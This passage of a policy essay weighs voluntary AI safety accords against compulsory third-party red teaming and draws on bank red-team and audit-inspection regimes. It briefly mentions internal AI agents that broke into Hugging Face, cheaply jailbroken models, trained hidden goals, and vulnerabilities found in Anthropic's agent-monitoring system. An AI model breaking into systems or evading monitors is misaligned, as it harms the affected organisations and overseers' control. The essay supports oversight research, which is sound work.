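The accord's supporters disagree about its purpose. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei's view is consistent with the text, which says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations. But the vice president said at the time that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

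### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, the signers promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

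The testing promise is close to empty because it applies only "where appropriate", so a developer that hired no testers could say that testing wasn't appropriate. The promise to share alerts could be more useful, because some attacks work on several companies' models and a company can act on a competitor's warning without trusting the competitor's tests. But the alerts will be less useful without Google and Meta.

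### Are voluntary schemes worth having?

Voluntary schemes are quick to set up. The White House framework on hacking tests took two months, and the accord's signatories should have auditors three months after signing. Illinois, by contrast, won't require audits until 2028.

A second argument is that governments know things that private testers can't. For example, much of the information needed to judge a model's advice on nuclear weapons is secret. The US National Nuclear Security Administration began testing Claude in 2024 and later helped Anthropic build a filter for dangerous nuclear questions by supplying warning signs it could share without revealing secrets. This is a convincing argument for government testers, but not for voluntary access, since a law could give the same experts a right to test.

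A better argument for keeping access voluntary is that developers may cooperate more. A developer that fears a fine may tell testers only what it must. OpenAI gave AISI prototypes and let it test safeguards one by one, which probably helped AISI find more flaws than it would have with the minimum access a reluctant company would give. But Fable 5 suggests that developers in voluntary schemes also have reasons to be careful about what they reveal.

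The main objection to voluntary accords is that a company can withdraw, and is most likely to do so when testing matters. Outside testing is easy to accept when a model is safe and the launch is months away, but much harder when testers find something alarming and a competitor is about to release a better model. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) raises a related doubt about whether the independent evaluations that Anthropic has chosen to allow will create meaningful oversight.

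A company can also stop honoring a voluntary commitment without openly withdrawing from it. Google and other developers made voluntary commitments on AI safety at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking them by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without publishing timely information about its safety tests. Google said it was keeping its commitments. Nobody had the authority to decide who was right, so the dispute had no formal consequences.

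Governments can also withdraw. Because CAISI stays silent about its findings, the public may learn only what developers choose to repeat, even if every American developer hands over its models on time.

I would still rather have the accord than not, mainly because it could lead companies with weak safeguards to have them audited. Google and xAI, whose models FAR.AI had found cheap to jailbreak, both signed. If their auditors test the safeguards properly and the companies act on the findings, their next models should cost much more to jailbreak. Outsiders could measure the difference in cost even if the audit reports stay private.

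## How could regulators require testing and check its quality?

AI regulators that want more than the accord's promises could borrow a good deal from two existing regimes, though they couldn't copy either outright. European bank supervisors make large banks undergo red teaming, and a US board inspects the firms that audit listed companies.

### How bank supervisors require red teaming

The Bank of England started the first big scheme of this kind, CBEST, in 2014. The European Central Bank (ECB) and the EU's national central banks followed in 2018 with a similar framework, TIBER-EU, which the ECB lists 20 countries as having adopted. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU law that has applied since January 2025, made these tests compulsory for many institutions. The ECB identifies which of the largest banks must take part, and those banks need a test at least every three years,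 according to A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025).

The law calls this "threat-led penetration testing". Testers imitate attackers who plausibly threaten the particular bank, and they attack its live systems. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) divides the work into preparation, testing and closure, and splits the testing into two parts:

1. *Preparation.* The supervisor tells the bank that a test is due and assigns a test manager. The bank forms a small control team and tells nobody else, including the security staff who will have to detect the attack. The control team proposes which critical functions to attack, and the supervisor has to approve the scope.
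2. *Threat intelligence.* An outside firm studies who would want to attack this bank and how they would do it. The control team chooses at least three scenarios from the results.
3. *Attack.* The red team spends at least 12 weeks trying to reach its targets unnoticed. If it gets stuck, the control team can give it a "leg-up", such as a password, so that it can test the defences behind the obstacle.
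4. *Closure.* The control team tells the security staff about the test. Attackers and defenders each write a report and then replay the attack together, and the bank draws up a plan for repairs.

CBEST has much the same stages. British regulators also publish the common weaknesses that its tests reveal, without naming the banks.

The supervisor decides who needs a test, approves the scope and the attack plan, monitors the test and reviews the repair plan, but it doesn't carry out any attacks itself. At the end, the test manager confirms that the test followed the rules and the authority issues a formal attestation, according to the ECB's *TIBER-EU Attestation Guidance* (2025). The attestation certifies only how the test was run, so a bank can get one even if the attackers reached every target.

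Banks hire and pay the testers themselves, but the largest banks can't use their own staff. The testers must show that they have relevant expertise, follow a recognised certification or code of conduct, and carry professional indemnity insurance. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) contains the detailed rules. According to A&O Shearman's *European Central Bank Publishes Paper on TIBER-EU*, the ECB has suggested that it would be hard to run a test from the legal standards alone. A law on AI red teaming would probably also need a manual to go with it.

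The comparison with AI fails in three ways. A bank loses its own money when thieves get in, so it has a reason to hire good attackers. An AI developer has less reason to, because most of the harm from an AI-assisted pandemic would fall on people who have no contract with it. Threat intelligence firms can study decades of cyber thefts from banks, but there are hardly any cases of AI-assisted biological attacks to study. Three years between tests is also far too long for AI models, which developers replace every few months.

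The secrecy used in bank tests would also work well for testing AI developers, though. Testers could open ordinary accounts on a chatbot and behave like someone trying to make a weapon, with only a handful of people at the developer knowing about the test. This would show whether the monitoring staff notice and how quickly they act, which a test of an unreleased model usually can't.

### How the United States inspects auditors

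After Enron's collapse, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to oversee the firms that audit listed companies. It inspects firms every year if they audit more than 100 such companies, and at least every three years if they audit fewer. Inspectors pick some of a firm's audits, mostly those that look risky and a few at random. They read the files and question the audit team rather than redo the audit, and they decide whether the evidence was good enough to support the opinion the firm signed.

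The board publishes the deficiencies it finds in individual audits. It keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality control private for 12 months and publishes them only if the firm hasn't fixed the problems by then, which gives firms a strong reason to act. The board can also fine a firm or bar it from auditing listed companies.

In the 2023 inspections, the board's staff concluded that 46% of the audits they reviewed lacked enough evidence for the auditor's opinion. The rate for all audits is lower, because inspectors look for risky ones, but 46% is still a poor result for a profession with settled standards and two decades of inspections. People at KPMG also obtained confidential lists of the audits that the board was about to inspect, and the firm used them to improve its files beforehand. It paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. An AI regulator would have to keep its choice of inspections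 secret too.

The bigger problem for AI is that an inspector can learn much less from a red team's file than from a financial auditor's. If an auditor never checked that a warehouse contained the stock on the books, the file will usually show it. A red team's file can be complete and in order even though a better team would have broken the model in an afternoon. An AI regulator therefore has to test the red team's skill as well as read its file. But there are perhaps only a dozen frontier developers, so the regulator could inspect every important test instead of a sample.

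### Seven decisions

A rule that requires testing has to settle at least seven things. The table compares DORA's answers with a reasonable set for frontier models.

| Decision | Large banks under DORA | A reasonable rule for frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a test | The supervisor designates the bank | Training compute, then a quick test of dangerous capabilities |
| Process or result | Process | Both |
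| Who picks and pays the tester | The bank does both, but must use outsiders | The developer pays and someone else picks |
| What access the tester gets | Live systems, with help if the tester gets stuck | Whatever the claim under test requires |
| Who sees the report | The supervisor gets a summary, the repair plan and evidence of how the test ran | The regulator gets everything and the public gets most of it |
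| What follows a serious finding | A repair plan | Repairs, and a power to delay or withdraw the model |
| When a retest is due | At least every three years | After any important change, with regular checks in between |

Training compute is a good first filter for deciding which models need testing, because a developer knows the figure before training ends and can't easily dispute it. But it is a rough measure of danger, since developers keep getting more capability from the same amount of compute. A capability threshold is closer to what matters, though someone must test the model to know whether it has crossed the threshold. The sensible compromise is to run a cheap capability test on every model above the compute limit and fully red-team those that do alarmingly well. This should happen before a company uses the model widely on its own staff's work, because the agents that broke into Hugging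 Face were internal. For ordinary companies, an agent's permissions are a better trigger for testing. The retailer's agent can issue refunds, so it needs more testing than one that only tells customers the opening hours.

Regulators could set rules for the testing process or for its result. A process rule might require two weeks of adaptive attacks by a qualified team. The best argument for it is that nobody knows the right pass mark, and a bad one would be worse than none. But a company can obey a process rule and ignore everything it learns. A result rule lets developers choose their methods, but it needs something measurable. In *Using Market Design to Improve Red Teaming of Generative AI Models*, Rehse, Valet and Walter, economists at the German research institute ZEW, suggest measuring how much money or skill it takes to get unwanted behaviour out of the model. FAR.AI's finding that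 two models cost less than $300 to jailbreak shows that testers can make such estimates. A regulator could set a minimum cost for severe misuse, but it would have to revise the figure often because better attacker models make attacks cheaper. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) offers a rubric that grades both the process and the outcomes, which seems the right combination.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body, funded by an industry fee, that would accredit auditors and assign them to companies. Testers would have less reason to please developers because their next job would come from the clearinghouse. However, the fee is opt-in, and developers with bad safeguards have the least reason to opt in. Making participation mandatory would fix this. Developers can reasonably say that they know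 which testers have the right skills and which they can trust with an unreleased model. They could keep a right to object to a particular tester over a security problem or a conflict of interest, as long as they had to give their reasons.

Government staff could also do the tests. In comments on a proposed framework, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argues that this could be faster and more independent than building a private testing industry from scratch, since there are only roughly five frontier labs. The argument is sound for so few labs, though CAISI's turnover and silence suggest that relying on one government tester is risky.

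A fixed list of what testers can access is easy to enforce but goes out of date, and Goyal and colleagues' results suggest that different audits need different kinds of access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving evaluators the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, plus anything else they ask for unless the developer gives them a specific reason for refusing. This is probably the best available rule, because refusals would be on record and a regulator could ask about them. Testers with good access may still learn little if they have no clear question to answer, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) suggests.

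Publishing full test reports would give criminals working attacks and might make staff more guarded with testers. If only the developer sees a report, outsiders can't tell whether it fixed anything. Charnock and colleagues want detailed public reports at least every quarter. The developer would have a narrow right to redact, and the evaluator would say whether the missing material affected the conclusions. A law could also require an unredacted copy for the regulator, which Illinois doesn't.

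Proposals differ on whether the government could block a model after serious findings. Amodei wants it to be able to block or reverse the release of a model that doesn't meet high safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic's June proposal also included civil penalties based on global revenue that rise with repeated violations, Quartz (2026) reported. Under the weaker framework that the Institute for Security and Technology examined, CAISI would have to test a model before release but couldn't block it, and the developer could release it if CAISI missed its deadline.

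If the developer can release the model by default when the deadline passes, it gains by answering questions slowly, but if it has to wait, an understaffed agency could delay a safe model for months. One fix is to pause the deadline while the developer is withholding something the tester needs, and to allow the agency a single extension. A regulator should also agree beforehand how severe a finding must be to justify withdrawal, because the lack of such an agreement made the Fable 5 dispute hard to settle.

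Charnock and colleagues prefer continuous assessment, with a targeted investigation after a serious incident or a big change. OpenAI can afford this, but the retailer can't. Desai describes a cheaper arrangement that combines accountants' standard security examinations with a separate certification for AI agents, which includes quarterly retests. An automated scan for old flaws is enough for small updates, but people should attack the system again after it gets a new tool, a new model or a weaker filter.

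### How can a regulator test the testers?

The usual starting point is accreditation, in which an accreditor can check a firm's staff, methods, security and finances before the firm does any work. The European Commission's AI Office has held a workshop on the qualifications and independence that outside evaluators need (European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*). But accreditation is weak evidence that a firm's recent work was good, because it mostly shows what the firm is capable of.

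The details of an accreditor's independence rules matter too. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's own standard, has glaring loopholes. According to the paper, the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. The standard also requires evaluators to disclose if a competitor of the company under test owns them, but doesn't expressly forbid that competitor from controlling them. A longer list of banned relationships would easily close these gaps. Bak-Coleman's complaint about future access is harder to fix, because no standard for evaluators can stop a developer from refusing to invite them back. Only a law that guarantees access, or having someone other than the developer assign the testers, can do that.

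*Sample re-testing* comes closest to checking the work itself. The regulator picks some finished tests at random and gives a second team the same version, threat model and number of hours. If the second team finds a serious flaw that the first missed, the regulator investigates why. For this to work, developers would have to keep a frozen copy of each tested system, including its filters. The second team should also use only attacker models that were available at the time of the first test, so that the first team isn't unfairly blamed for lacking later tools.

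*Planted flaws* measure testers' skill more directly. Approved bodies already check US medical laboratories in a similar way, by sending them samples with known contents that they must handle like patients' samples. The regulator could add ten weaknesses to a copy of the retailer's agent, such as a search tool that returns other customers' addresses or a filter that doesn't work in Portuguese. The testers wouldn't know which of their jobs had planted flaws.

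Suppose a team finds eight of the ten. Its estimated detection rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 97% (the 95% confidence interval). A team that detects only half of such flaws would still find at least eight of ten about 5% of the time. With 80 found out of 100, the range narrows to about 71% to 87%, but few regulators could invent 100 realistic flaws for one test.

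The regulator can use the result to estimate how many real flaws are left. If the same team found 12 real flaws, and that was 80% of them, there were about 15 in total and it missed about three. The ends of the range give an estimate of between zero and about 15 missed flaws.

Scoring teams on planted flaws assumes that real flaws are equally hard to find, which may well be false. If all ten planted flaws are permission errors, the score doesn't measure whether the team could talk the model into a bad refund over a long conversation. The regulator also can't plant flaws to test for kinds of attack it hasn't thought of. A team could find every planted flaw by reporting hundreds of doubtful ones, so the regulator has to count false reports as well.

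Planting flaws in a model is harder than planting them in a system, because someone has to train them in. Researchers have trained hidden goals into models, as Goyal and colleagues describe. The regulator would have to keep the altered model away from anything the public uses, and change the flaws regularly so that testers don't learn to recognise the kind of flaws it plants.

Regulators could also estimate how many flaws testers missed, without planting any, by having two teams test the same model. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws, another finds 15, and ten are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's flaws. If it also found half of all the flaws, the total is 30. The teams found 25 different flaws between them, so about five remain undiscovered. If only five flaws were on both lists, the same calculation would give a total of 60, with 30 undiscovered.

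Ecologists estimate animal populations this way, by catching, marking and recapturing animals. The method works only if the teams search independently and every flaw is about equally easy to find. In practice both teams will tend to find the easy flaws, so their lists overlap too much and the estimate comes out too low and is better treated as a minimum. A small overlap is still a useful warning that many flaws remain unfound, and getting it takes little extra work if a developer already has several evaluators, as the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls for.

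*Sanctions* should depend on why a team failed. Even honest testers will miss some planted flaws, and fining them for it would push them towards easy jobs. A team that scores poorly should get fewer or simpler assignments until it improves. The regulator should fine a team and remove it from the register if it conceals a flaw, invents results or takes money for a favourable report. The PCAOB's practice of publishing a criticism only if the firm doesn't fix the problem would also suit small evaluators, since a single published criticism might put them out of business.

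### Comparing the proposals

The ZEW plan, from April 2024, is the most precise about incentives. It separates four roles: the developer, an organiser who runs the exercise, red teamers who attack the model, and validators who judge whether an attack worked and how harmful the result was. Red teamers earn more for harmful and novel findings. ZEW's *AI Act* explains that the developer has a reason to test thoroughly beforehand because it funds the exercise and pays less when red teamers find fewer flaws.

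If an organiser charges $100,000 plus $5,000 for each flaw found, a developer whose model has 40 findable flaws pays $300,000, or $150,000 if it fixes 30 of them first. That saving might influence a small company, but a frontier developer would hardly notice it. Red teamers who are paid per flaw can also expect to earn less from a safer model, so the best ones may stay away, and the model could then get a clean result because hardly anyone looked for flaws. The organiser could avoid this by paying red teamers for their time as well. Because the developer would pay less if the red team were weak, it shouldn't choose the organiser, although in ZEW's design it commissions one.

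*Frontier AI Auditing*, with its assurance levels, is stronger on what auditors should see and how confident readers can be in the findings. It doesn't recommend a particular way to pay auditors, so it combines well with the clearinghouse or a modified version of ZEW's plan.

Singer and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment. They advise California on how to carry out SB 53, under which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and government bodies verify it. They argue that AI changes so quickly that early rules may be wrong and late ones useless, so a law should first produce evidence. They say California will need to strengthen its evaluation ecosystem and ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The approach makes sense for a state that is still learning, but verification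 is currently the weaker part of it because California doesn't require anyone outside the company to test the model. According to CalMatters, Governor Newsom asked a group of experts in September to report back in November on whether to require evaluators inside the most advanced companies and whether to set standards for an adequate audit.

Amodei (2026) goes furthest in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI that improves itself without people, and control over the pace of frontier development. Amodei says Anthropic has already begun working with embedded evaluators. In an early trial in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, and found several vulnerabilities that the company hadn't known about,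 Charnock and colleagues report. This is good evidence that embedded evaluators can find vulnerabilities, though the trial involved only one person and part of one company's system. Evaluators who work inside a company for years may start to think like its employees, so rotating them would be wise.

The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil-liberties group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed scheme could overlook the most important risks, neglect the harms that hurt people most, or protect companies more than the public. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement and lets employers decide whether theirs do. The frontier proposals have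 a similar gap, since most concern catastrophes. An insurer whose model overcharges disabled customers could comply with all of them.

A legislature choosing now would probably do best to combine Charnock and colleagues' access rules, testers assigned by a clearinghouse, and ZEW's separation of attackers from judges. None of these depends on the others, so a government could start with whichever is easiest to pass.

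### Objections to compulsory testing

The most likely failure is that required testing becomes a box-ticking exercise. *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* (Bogen, 2025) argues that vague terms let an audit look rigorous while ignoring real risks. The PCAOB's record suggests that inspections reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. Planting flaws for testers to find is a better defence than more paperwork, because a team can't find them by filling in a form. But planted flaws check only the testers, and a legislature can still write a scope that leaves out everything important.

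*There aren't enough qualified testers.* Only a few hundred people worldwide do this work full-time. That is a good reason to phase in a mandate, but a much weaker reason to reject one. A rule that covered thousands of companies next year would mainly produce bad tests, while a rule for a dozen developers is feasible, particularly if it starts with one or two areas of risk and comes with funding. LawAI describes a federal bill that would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, ten times its current budget, and put it in charge of independent verification organisations. Compulsory testing would also create steady demand for testers, which would give people a reason to train.

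Charnock and colleagues accept that embedding evaluators in a lab raises the risk that someone steals secrets or lets them slip, partly because evaluators will see some by accident. They suggest vetting, supervision, limits on what evaluators can take out of the building and a waiting period before joining a competitor. Developers already trust thousands of employees under similar rules, so a few dozen more people probably add little risk. Evaluators with access to several labs are the exception, because one careless or corrupt person could leak secrets from all of them.

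Cost is a much stronger objection to compulsory testing for start-ups and businesses like the retailer than for the companies that Illinois covers. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that an audit costs up to $600,000, which even the smallest covered company could afford, since it is 0.12% of that company's revenue. For a business like the retailer, a three-week test might cost more than the agent saves. Desai, whose firm would profit from a mandate, also says that expectations should match the risks, and ZEW suggests subsidies for small firms. For most small firms, a simple rule about permissions, such as a hard limit on refunds, would prevent more harm than compulsory red teaming.

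*The big developers will write the rules.* Much of the wording of the Massachusetts amendment already comes from Anthropic's proposals. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow, and asks whether the industry should police itself. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, from the opposite side of politics, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". Two contributors to *Trust but Verify* have also since joined big developers, one going to Anthropic and the other to OpenAI.

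A company can be right to support a rule that benefits it, so the safest check is to ask whom each provision would hurt. Assigned testers, guaranteed access and full reports to the regulator would be inconvenient for Anthropic too. A costly licence for every new model, however small, would mostly hurt its competitors. Waiting periods before regulators' staff can take jobs at AI companies, and seats for independent researchers on the bodies that write standards, would also help limit companies' influence over the rules.

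*A certificate will make people feel safer than they are.* Desai notes that customers may mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for an endorsement of the whole system. Bank supervisors avoid some of this confusion by attesting only that a test followed the rules, and an AI regulator could do the same. It could also forbid companies to advertise a report as proof of safety, and require each certificate to list the version tested, the attackers the testers imitated and everything the testers left out. The certificate should lapse as soon as it no longer describes the product, which for the retailer would be the day someone gives the agent a new tool.
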